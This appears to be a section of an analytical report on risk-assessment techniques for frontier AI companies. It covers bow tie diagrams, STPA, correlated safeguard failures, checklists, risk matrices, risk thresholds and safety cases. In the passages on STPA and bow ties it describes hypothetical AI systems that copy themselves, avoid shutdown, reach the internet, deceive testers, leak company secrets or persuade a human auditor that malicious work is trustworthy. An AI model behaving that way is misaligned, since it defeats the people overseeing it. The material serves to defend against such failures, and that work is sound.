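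Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of how accurate cross-impact analysis is. They hope that consistent forecasts will be more accurate, which is plausible but untested. Because evidence is lacking and the technique is complicated, they only "encourage" companies to use it, and only before especially important decisions such as a deployment. They advise starting with free software and the company's own staff, and asking for probabilities instead of ratings on a scale.

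## Techniques for checking safeguards: bow tie diagrams and STPA

A company can know how often people will try to misuse its model and still not know whether its safeguards would stop them. The review covers two techniques for checking this. Bow tie analysis is quick and simple. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is slower and more complex, but it can reveal problems that a bow tie diagram cannot show.

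### Drawing a bow tie

In a bow tie like Chin's, the safeguards on the left, between the causes and the undesired event, are preventive, while those on the right are reactive and limit the consequences. In the manufacturing example that Koessler and Schuett use, the event is a faulty product. One cause is that workers pick up the wrong material, which labels help to prevent. One consequence is unhappy customers, and the safeguard against this is inspecting products before they leave the warehouse.

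In a bow tie diagram for a misuse risk, the event in the middle might be a user obtaining dangerous biological help from a model.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The model learned dangerous material in training | Filtering the training data |
| Left | The user disguises a harmful request | Training the model to refuse; a filter on its answers |
| Left | The user gets into an account with fewer restrictions | Identity checks |
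| Right | The user comes back for more help | Monitoring; suspending the account |
| Right | The user tries to act on the help | Reports to the police; checks by suppliers of biological materials |
| Right | People fall ill | Public health response |

The company controls all the safeguards on the left side of the bow tie diagram but few of those on the right. Once the user has the model's help, the company can close the account and tell the police, but after that it depends on other people to limit the harm.

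A safeguard is easily put on the wrong side of a bow tie diagram. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the event of an AI providing information on making dangerous bioweapons, and lists censoring the model's output as a reactive safeguard. But if the censoring works, nobody receives the information, so the event hasn't happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* has a similar problem, because it includes human oversight among the safeguards that should help after a human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent. A company that makes this mistake will think it has safeguards for after the event when it only has ones that prevent it.

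Both examples also list red teaming as a preventive safeguard, although it finds weaknesses for the company to fix rather than stopping any user. More detailed bow ties have a separate place for activities that maintain the safeguards and for conditions that could make a safeguard fail.

Koessler and Schuett suggest drawing a bow tie for a model that copies itself during or just after training. The model might have access to extra hardware, or persuade someone to provide it. To prevent this, the company could cut the training computers off from outside networks and require several people to approve any access. If the model copies itself anyway, staff may not know whether they have found every copy, so the reactive safeguards include software that looks for copies and a response plan. Access controls appear on both sides of this diagram. If they fail, the company loses some of its protection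 against both the event and its consequences, but the diagram doesn't show that these losses are connected.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose that users make 10 attempts a year to get dangerous biological help, and that a filter and a monitor each miss one in ten. If the two fail independently, as layers of protection analysis requires, 0.1 attempts get through per year, or one every ten years. Now suppose that in 5% of attempts a shared fault disables both. The user may have found a phrasing that neither of them recognises, or a bad software update may have switched both off. In the other 95% of attempts they fail independently, as before. The result is

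$$10 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) \approx 0.6$$

attempts a year, or about one every 20 months. The shared fault accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6.

A third safeguard that also fails one time in ten helps very little if the same fault disables it, since 0.51 attempts a year still get through. If the fault doesn't affect the third safeguard, the figure drops to 0.06. So a company adding a safeguard should pick one that works differently from those it has, even if it is a little less reliable.

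To find a shared fault, testers have to run the same attempts against both safeguards and count how often both fail. Testing each safeguard separately won't reveal the fault. If each one's failure rate of one in ten already includes it, 0.53 attempts a year get through, but the separate results are the same as they would be if the safeguards were independent.

Aircraft engineers have had this problem with real safeguards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a lithium-ion battery whose maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system that was supposed to clear smoke by opening valves, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves couldn't move and the smoke stayed in the aircraft.

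With AI, the shared fault could be in a model. If a company builds its filter and its monitor on the same model, a request that gets past one will probably get past the other. Safeguards can also lose their independence gradually through small variations in everyday work, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. For example, staff who review an AI agent's code may come to trust the automated monitor and only skim what it has passed. Their review then tends to fail whenever the monitor does, even though the company still has two safeguards on paper.

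Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that a bow tie diagram ignores interactions between causes, consequences and safeguards, and they advise against using it for problems such as competition between companies. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using bow ties, partly because the diagram needs a clear central event, and people might lose control of AI too gradually for there to be one.

Koessler and Schuett add that a bow tie often only records what people already know. That can still be useful. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers had developers of AI agents fill in a bow tie for a risk they had tried to reduce, and asked what difficulties and trade-offs each preventive safeguard had involved. But a company should guard the finished diagram, because it shows an attacker which safeguards to beat.

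### How STPA works

STPA is built on one of the lessons Dobbe took from Leveson, that reliable parts don't make a system safe. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is a ferry service in Washington state. A local car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board, even though no part of any car had failed, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

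Leveson and Thomas explain the method using the wheel brakes of an airliner. The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system can't accept, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. Next they list hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, or more specifically, that it doesn't slow down enough after landing. Brake failure is a cause rather than a hazard, and analysts who start with causes tend to overlook the less obvious ones. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as that the aircraft must slow down at a certain rate within a certain time of landing.

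The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The flight crew control a brake computer, which controls the hydraulics, which control the wheels. Commands go down the diagram, and feedback, such as the speed of the wheels, comes back up. Each controller also has a "process model", meaning its information about what is going on, for instance whether the aircraft is flying, rolling or standing still. (Dobbe looked for the same elements in the Dutch benefits scandal.)

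For every command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the automatic brakes |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The computer doesn't brake after landing |
| The command itself is dangerous in the situation | The computer brakes during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer brakes too long after touchdown |
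| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Leveson and Thomas say this list is provably complete. That may be true of the four kinds, but analysts may still miss situations in which a command is dangerous.

The last step is to look for causes. The computer might not brake after landing because it has broken or lost power, which an older method would also find. A subtler cause involves the anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes when the wheels start to slide. During this pulsing, the wheel speed signal can briefly drop to zero, so the computer treats the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. The signal may be correct, since a locked wheel isn't turning, but the aircraft is still moving. The crew could switch off a computer that behaves strangely, but may not if their procedures don't tell them to.

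### STPA for a model in training

Koessler and Schuett think STPA is more useful for controlling AI systems than for aligning them. They outline an analysis for a company that is about to train an unusually capable model. The system consists of the model, the hardware and software for training it, and the people involved. The loss to prevent is the model escaping human control. The hazards include the model avoiding shutdown, copying or improving itself, getting onto the internet, and working with other models. The controllers are engineers, researchers, managers and automated mechanisms, including other AI systems. They can shut the model down, and they get feedback from tests during training.

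The four kinds of unsafe command are easy to apply to stopping a training run, though the outline doesn't list individual commands. The engineers might not stop a run that has become dangerous. They might stop harmless runs so often that managers make later runs harder to stop. They might act only after the model has copied itself. Or they might restart the run before finding out what went wrong.

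*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies timing and duration as particularly hard to get right, because AI can act much faster than the people who control it. Carlucci and colleagues raise the same concern about a 30-minute monitoring delay, a figure they took from public material.

Koessler and Schuett suggest that many failures of control could have the same cause, a model that deceives or manipulates people. In one of their examples, a researcher secretly becomes convinced that the model is conscious and gives it internet access to "liberate" it.

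The comparison with aircraft only partly holds for a model that deceives its testers. The wheel speed signal misleads the brake computer by accident, and engineers can design around the problem once they know about it. A model caught deceiving its testers may find another way to do it. With STPA, the company can work out which decisions depend on its test results and what would happen if those results were wrong, but it needs some other way to find out whether they are wrong.

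### More causes, or different ones?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all of the many comparisons with older techniques, STPA found every cause that the older techniques did and many more, often involving software, and took much less time and money. For evidence, they point to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA. Koessler and Schuett, citing a textbook on risk assessment, report the opposing view that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones.

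Published comparisons often favour STPA. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* applied STPA to a wheel brake system that aviation's standard safety process uses as a worked example, and found hazards that the standard process had left out, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, an older method that looks at how each function of a system could go wrong.

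But the result of a case study depends heavily on who does the analysis, and the researchers in the aviation study believed that the standard process was too limited for modern aircraft. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a fairer test, in which 21 students with no favourite method used STPA, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but it took beginners longer, which counts against Leveson and Thomas's claim about time.

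The best evidence that the methods find different hazards comes from *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), which applied both to a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Together, the two analyses found 30 hazards. Both found 11, only STPA found another 11, and only FMEA found the remaining eight. (A diagram in the paper gives 13, 9 and 8, apparently because two of the shared hazards each count as two in the FMEA.) Six of the eight that STPA missed involved a component failure, but STPA gave more detailed causes for the hazards it found, such as signals that arrive late.

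The method for counting fish gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analyses missed. STPA caught 11 of the 19 that FMEA found. If it caught the same share of all the hazards there are, the total is

$$22 \div \frac{11}{19} = 38$$

so about eight are missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because obvious hazards tend to end up on both. One gap is easy to see. Neither analysis found a single hazard involving human error, although the system relies on warning a driver.

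So Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do is wrong in at least this case. An AGI company that adopts STPA should run a simpler method alongside it, and FMEA would be a reasonable choice, even though Koessler and Schuett rejected it.

### Trials on AI systems

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. In these interviews, held in the summer of 2022, the interviewer explained FMEA and STPA and asked for their first impressions.

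Participants liked the structure both methods offered, and many liked that STPA begins with the people who have something to lose. But they found it hard to decide where a system ends, and one scientist said that getting people to write down a model of an entire system was very difficult. They also wondered how either method could work for something with no defined use, such as a large language model. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants were reacting to a description, since nobody in the study carried out an STPA. The interviews also left too little time for the search for causes, which is where STPA is supposed to have its advantage.

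*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which shares two of the same researchers, applied STPA to a Dutch program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that chooses insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The steps worked for all three, but needed some changes for AI. One difficulty is agreeing on the losses, because what counts as harm from an image generator is more disputed than whether a plane crash is a loss. The analysis also took a lot of contact with the developers. For the insulin program, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months.

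None of these systems could cause a catastrophe. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) chose a system closer to what worries AGI companies, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and may try to leak the company's secrets. The scenario came from a published sketch of a safety case and included automated monitors, a human auditor and a team that can shut the agent down. Mylius listed ways each command could be unsafe and looked for the causes of four of them. Two of the four could happen without anything breaking. In one, the team delays a shutdown because it is under pressure to finish its research. In the other, the agent persuades the auditor that malicious work is trustworthy, which can happen only if the agent can communicate with the auditor and the auditor can be persuaded.

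Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This is plausible, but an experienced manager might well have mentioned deadline pressure in an ordinary meeting. To settle the question, a second team would have to analyse the same scenario without STPA. Mylius proposes a similar comparison as a pilot. One or two people at an AI company would analyse a single threat with STPA, compare their results with what the company's current methods have found, and track the cost. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks.

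STPA may take less effort than its reputation suggests. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used it to study the reliability of the company's services. If Google had known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have avoided at least four major incidents.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a whole AI company instead of one agent. They had no access to a real company, so they built a generic one from public documents. Alongside STPA they used two related methods, one for early designs and one for the ways in which everyday work departs from the plan. The method for early designs gave the most specific results. The documents name somebody who can widen the use of a model inside the company, but nobody who can narrow it or who has the authority to pause it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have such people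 without saying so publicly.

They also concede that other analysts working from the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. This makes STPA a poor way for a regulator to compare companies. It matters less within one company, because two analysts who disagree can compare their diagrams.

AI may eventually do much of this work. Mylius argues that language models can help more with STPA than with an open-ended discussion, because STPA consists of small, clearly defined tasks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. The hazards include a report issued with unresolved errors and an analysis steered by a tampered description of the system. If a company used its own model to analyse the safeguards around that model, the analysis and the safeguards could also share a fault,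 just as a filter and a monitor built on the same model could.

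## Techniques for deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Once a company has identified a risk, estimated its likelihood and checked its safeguards, it still has to decide whether to go ahead. For this step, Koessler and Schuett chose checklists and risk matrices. Both work only if the company already knows how much risk it will accept, and their 2023 review gave no advice on how to decide that.

### Checklists

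A checklist is a set of questions that staff answer whenever a certain situation comes up. It may come with decision rules, such as that researchers must talk to a manager before publishing a paper that could help someone make a weapon. Alternatively, a risk team may review every completed checklist. The best-known checklists of this kind are impact assessments, in which staff answer questions about a project's effects on, for example, privacy or the environment.

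Koessler and Schuett suggest checklists for frequent decisions that are minor individually but could add up, such as which research to start, how to train a model, what to publish and what to tell outsiders. They found few checklists for catastrophic risks from AI. One was for individual researchers deciding whether to pursue a project, and took into account that the same project often advances both safety and dangerous capabilities. Checklists let a company involve all its employees in evaluating risks while keeping control of the questions, which is more useful the larger the company is.

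A checklist can easily miss the adding up, though. Suppose that staff make 200 such decisions a year, and that each raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. Most people would approve every one of them. But the total is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{200} \approx 0.02$$

or 2% a year. Somebody has to keep track of the sum, because nobody can see it from a single form.

Koessler and Schuett warn that employees may find checklists annoying, and ignore them or fill them in superficially. They suggest keeping the lists short, explaining their purpose and monitoring their use. Monitoring is probably the most important, because employees have an incentive to be careless. If two of the 200 decisions are dangerous, an employee who ticks "no" every time without reading the question is right 99% of the time, while ticking "yes" means a delay and a meeting with a manager. A company could check a random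 sample of the "no" answers, which would at least give employees a reason to read the questions.

Fixed questions also miss dangers that their author didn't think of. Open questions are better at finding these dangers, but answering them well takes more expertise, so the checklist loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

### Building a risk matrix

OpenAI's analysis of Codex used a risk matrix, in which each combination of severity and probability led to a decision. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the technique. Companies usually give each scale three to five levels and state the period that the probabilities cover. They often colour each cell by priority and set rules for the colours, for example that staff must always reduce a risk in a red cell.

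Koessler and Schuett start from a risk matrix by Heidy Khlaaf, the lead author of the Codex analysis, and propose three changes for AGI companies. The first adds a new top level of consequence, "global", above "catastrophic", which in Khlaaf's matrix already covers a single death. The second gives consequence more weight than likelihood. A global risk at the third of five likelihood levels could still get the highest priority, while a "major" risk, two levels less severe, would get only the second-highest even at the highest likelihood.

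The third change is to replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how easily the harm could happen given the safeguards in place. The company would rate vulnerability as high, medium or low, based on what it learned from bow tie diagrams and STPA, and perhaps on how fast the harm would develop. Assessors would then not have to guess the probability of something that has never happened. This makes most sense when an attacker is looking for weaknesses and will probably find them. It works less well for accidents, because two equally vulnerable systems may have very different chances of an accident.

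Even with these changes, final outcomes are hard to place on a matrix. A trillion deaths are clearly worse than 100 million, but Koessler and Schuett see no easy way to compare either with lasting environmental damage or with a society that can no longer tell what is true. They suggest companies could instead rate sources of risk, such as users getting around a particular safeguard.

The ratings depend on how finely the company divides the sources of risk. If it rates anything above 1% a year as "likely", a 4% chance of an attack with a new pathogen is rated likely. But if the assessors list eight types of pathogen separately, at 0.5% each, none of them is rated likely, although the danger is the same. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep the level of detail consistent, and warn that two risks of the lowest priority don't add up to one of the next priority.

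### When a matrix is worse than guessing

A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one, a more serious problem that they don't mention. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that this can happen often enough to make a matrix "worse than useless".

A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A matrix with two levels on each axis might score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high. A risk that is high on both axes rates high, one that is low on both rates low, and the rest rate medium. A risk with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 would then rate medium, and one with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 would rate low. But the expected loss, which is frequency times severity, is 0.065 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so a company that followed the matrix would deal with the smaller risk first.

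These numbers are not a freak case. As Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Cox's argument uses risks whose frequency falls as their severity $s$ rises, along a straight line. Both risks above lie on the line where frequency is $0.75 - s$. The expected loss on this line is

$$s(0.75 - s) \approx 0.141 - (s - 0.375)^2$$

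which is largest in the middle, at a severity of 0.375. A risk on the line rates low if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, which is exactly where the expected loss is above 0.125. Everywhere else it rates medium. So every medium risk on the line is smaller than every low one.

If severities are spread evenly along the line, a third of the risks rate low and two thirds medium. Two risks picked at random get different ratings in four cases out of nine, and the matrix then always gives the smaller risk the higher rating. In the other five cases the ratings are equal. Someone who used the matrix and tossed a coin when the ratings were equal would pick the larger risk only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time.

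Larger matrices produce fewer mistakes but don't eliminate them. The blog Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. On a graph of frequency against severity, risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards, while the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, a curve would cross that edge, and some green risks near it would be larger than some red ones. To avoid this, a matrix needs at least one more colour in between. Cox also required that small changes not turn a green risk straight into a red one, and that equal risks have the same colour as far as possible. With three levels on each axis and three colours, only one colouring meets all the requirements. The bottom row and the left column are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three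 are yellow.

On a risk matrix that follows Cox's rules, even a global catastrophe is green if it is in the lowest likelihood class, because that class goes down to zero and therefore includes catastrophes that are practically impossible. An AGI company could avoid this problem with a scale on which each level is ten times as likely as the one below and the lowest has a floor, such as one in a million. But its staff would then have to be able to tell a likelihood of one in a million from one in 100,000.

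### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Vatanpour and colleagues tested this with data on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, which should have made them hard for a matrix to rank. Yet infections with higher ratings also had higher expected harm. The researchers got the reversal that Cox had predicted only after they added four hypothetical infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. Lack of detail was a bigger problem in practice, because the infections rated as low risk differed in expected harm by a factor of about 1,000.

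The same data give a reason to doubt Cox's use of expected harm to judge rankings. On the researchers' figures, HIV is 10,000 times as severe as hepatitis G and 10,000 times as rare, so the two have the same expected harm. A blood bank might still reasonably worry more about HIV. If severity deserves extra weight, as Koessler and Schuett suggest, some of the rankings Cox counts as mistakes may be sensible. But the matrix in the first example is still wrong even if the company squares the severity, because the risk it rates low is still the larger one, at 0.056 against 0.042.

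Other defenders of matrices value the discussion that goes into a rating. Talbot (2018), who has written several online articles about matrices, thinks this discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, and that a matrix helps keep a workshop on track. In a later reply to the critics, Talbot objects that they study poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information that goes into them. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman, who worked on crewed spaceflight, describes a better-defined kind. Engineers give the five levels on each axis a specific technical meaning for each part of the spacecraft, and a board discusses every risk before placing it on the matrix.

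Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but shouldn't rely on them alone. That is reasonable advice for a hospital or a space programme, but Koessler and Schuett's strong recommendation of matrices for AGI companies is harder to defend. They suggest using one matrix to compare catastrophic risks from AI with financial, legal and reputational ones. Such a matrix would combine rare, severe risks with frequent, minor ones, which is the pattern that Cox found most dangerous. A company with a new technology also can't define the matrix's levels as precisely as a spacecraft engineer can. A matrix is still useful for showing a board of directors many risks at once, but assessors who have numerical estimates for two risks should compare those directly.

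### The missing risk tolerance

Someone also has to decide which cells of the risk matrix are red. That decision depends on the company's risk tolerance, the level of risk it is prepared to bear. A checklist has the same problem, because a rule that sends risky projects to a manager is useless until staff know what counts as risky.

Koessler and Schuett say in a footnote that they "simply assume" a company has already defined its risk tolerance, and at the end of the review they list how to define it as an open question. Leaving it out was reasonable, since ISO 31000 treats setting the criteria as a separate task from risk assessment. But no AGI company had an established tolerance for catastrophe. An airline that follows the review's advice can take its limit from a regulator, whereas an AGI company in 2023 would have had to invent the most important part of its risk matrix, the line between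 acceptable and unacceptable risk.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A year later, the same two researchers and their GovAI colleague Markus Anderljung took up the question in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper distinguishes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for example that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a terrorist group getting such a weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

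Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of harm. People ultimately care about risk, but it is very hard to estimate. Capabilities are easier to estimate than risk and a better indicator of harm than compute. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use compute thresholds only to pick out models that need a closer look. They also recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

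An invented example shows how to get from one to the other. Suppose a company will accept at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe. It expects two terrorist groups a year to try to make a biological weapon with the model's help, and it thinks that one working weapon in 100 would cause a catastrophe. If the model raises each group's chance of success by $u$, the company needs

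$$2 \times u \times 0.01 \le 0.0001$$

so $u$ can be at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. The capability threshold is the level of skill in biology at which the model would help that much. With safeguards that stop nine attempts out of ten, the company could release a model that would otherwise add five points.

But if 20 groups try instead of two, the limit on $u$ is ten times lower, and the company doesn't know how many groups there are. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have the intelligence on attackers while companies have the information about their models, so neither can easily do the calculation alone.

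They still see advantages in setting a risk threshold. It makes a company consider how likely harm is, whereas companies setting capability thresholds had mostly considered whether harm was possible. It lets the company hold different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to the same standard. And because the company chooses the limit in advance, it can't decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate.

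The last advantage is weaker than it sounds because the company can still change the estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold gives companies an incentive to make low estimates, and suggest that regulators check them or require outside assessors. They also want thresholds to "inform" decisions without determining them while the estimates are unreliable. A company whose estimate is over the limit may therefore go ahead if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate, and with AI it nearly always will. Their proposal is more useful if crossing the threshold automatically triggers a step such as notifying the board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. The company could still dispute the estimate, but it would have to convince someone else.

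### Limits in other industries

Nuclear power and aviation have had numerical limits for decades. The figures below for American reactors come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four regulated industries. The other figures come from Koessler and colleagues.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, US | A failure that would prevent a safe landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
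| Nuclear, US | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Nuclear, US | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| Nuclear, UK | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Nuclear, Netherlands | An accident that kills $10 \times N$ people | 1 in 100,000, divided by $N^2$, per year |

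When a risk falls between the two British figures, the operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The 2023 review rejected this principle, but the 2024 paper treats it as a separate kind of criterion, which many industries use between two thresholds. Behrens and Özcan add that British nuclear regulation relies more on this principle than on the numbers, and that operators argue in a safety case that they have met it.

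The limits are hard to compare because they use different units. If an airline's 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a limit of one in a billion per flight hour allows a 0.3% chance per year of each type of failure across the fleet. The choice of unit would matter even more for AI. Under a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations, a service with a billion conversations a day could have one every day.

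How strict a limit is also depends on which dangers it covers. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and the blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, only slightly more lenient than the old total of 90.

Copying a number from another industry would therefore be a poor way to set a threshold for AI, although Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have set theirs by copying. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, but their limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The Dutch formula is especially strict about large accidents. For a million deaths, it would give a limit of one in a million billion per year, which is too low for anyone to show that an AI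 system, or almost anything else, meets it.

The alternative is to weigh the technology's benefits against its harm. The shipping industry borrowed aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths and used company revenue to measure benefit. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, and the people who gain from a model may not be the people it endangers.

There are good reasons not to let AI companies alone decide how much risk is acceptable. In all four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines), government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and firms have to show that they meet it. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the limits than companies do. Most of the experts in the 2024 survey on thresholds also firmly rejected the idea that AI companies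 alone should set them.

### AI risk thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Governments have shown interest in risk thresholds but have not set a numerical one. At the AI Action Summit in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds, according to the OECD's account, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by committing signatories to "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The companies still choose the thresholds, and a measurable threshold, such as a test score, need not be a risk threshold.

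Companies' policies mostly contain capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these policies, and every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way of measuring them.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that thresholds for cyberattacks generally lack probabilities, so a model is either over the threshold or under it. Some policies do contain numbers, but these tend to describe how much a model would help an attacker or how bad an attack would be. They don't limit how likely an attack may become, which a risk threshold also needs to do.

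Jackson and colleagues also criticise comparing a new model with AI that is already available. Koessler and colleagues had recommended limiting the increase in risk that a model causes, at least for dangers such as cyberattacks that exist without AI, but had left open whether the baseline should include existing models. If the baseline includes them and each new model may add up to 0.1 percentage points of risk, ten releases can add a full percentage point without any of them crossing the threshold. Measuring every model against a world without AI would prevent this. But a company could then exceed the limit because of what its competitors had released, and holding back its own model would do little to reduce the risk.

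## Where safety cases appeared, and did not, in the governance writing of 2023

A company that has set a threshold still has to convince somebody that its model is below that threshold. In British nuclear power and offshore oil, operators make this kind of argument in a safety case. But safety cases are not among the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett chose in July 2023, or in their 35 rows of rejected techniques. Nor are they in the spring survey's 50 statements or the 50 further practices that respondents suggested.

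Heidy Khlaaf recommended safety cases for AI in March 2023, in a paper that Koessler and Schuett cite repeatedly. By October, people were arguing about whether AI companies should have to show that their models were safe, though they didn't always use the term "safety case".

### The closest statements in the survey

Two of the survey's statements propose something close to a safety case. According to statement 22, companies should publish their internal risk assessments, or at least summaries, leaving out anything too sensitive or dangerous to publish, and should justify accepting the remaining risks. Of the 37 people who rated this optional statement, 32 agreed and one disagreed.

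Company staff liked the idea better on average than academics did (1.65 against 1.00), which is surprising because companies would have to do the publishing, but one academic's answer appears to account for nearly all of the difference. The academics' mean has a standard error of 0.63, which is large enough to work out the individual answers. The figures fit six academics, five of whom agreed and one of whom strongly disagreed. Without that one person, the academics' mean is 1.6.

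Statement 37 is that companies should not open-source a powerful model unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe. Of the 51 respondents, 43 agreed and seven disagreed, and no compulsory statement had more respondents disagree.

Only statement 37 forbids something until the company has shown that it is safe. Statement 16, by contrast, asks companies to pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so they may carry on until they find a problem. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose that companies test 100 models, of which ten are dangerous:

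| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 4 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 5 | 45 |
| Apparently safe | 1 | 45 |

If companies stop only when they find danger, they stop four models and go ahead with six dangerous ones. Going ahead only when a model appears safe lets just one dangerous model through, but it also holds back 45 harmless ones. Holding back that many harmless models is a major drawback, which explains why somebody might agree with statement 16 but not statement 37.

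A safety case combines a justification with a burden of proof, the two ideas covered by statements 22 and 37 of the GovAI survey. Of the 51 respondents, 32 agreed with statement 22 and 43 with statement 37, so at least 24 agreed with both. Those people might well have endorsed safety cases if GovAI had asked. But a quarter of respondents didn't feel able to rate enterprise risk management, so many might not have known the term "safety case" either.

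Even together, the two statements require much less than a safety case. A company could satisfy statement 22 by writing that the benefits outweigh the risks. Statement 37 doesn't specify who has to accept the demonstration, and it covers only open-sourcing, so a company could offer the same model through its own app without demonstrating anything.

Of the practices that respondents added, the closest to a safety case is an annual report on the predicted and actual impacts of a company's work, with the evidence and assumptions behind them. Many safety cases would benefit from comparing predictions with results in this way. But an annual report covers a whole company and may come out long after a release, while an operator normally needs an accepted safety case before it starts operating. GovAI rephrased all the suggestions to keep respondents anonymous, so a respondent's original wording may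 have been closer.

Participants in the survey's workshop also raised two topics related to safety cases. They wanted research into an ideal "system card", the document that a company publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They also asked what tests could disprove a claim that an AI system is aligned, a question that a safety case for a very capable model would need to answer.

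### What the review left open

Koessler and Schuett end their review with questions for further research, including how AGI companies should document and report risk assessment results, and whether and how to share them with researchers, auditors or governments. The review lists several existing formats, including system cards and the traditional risk register.

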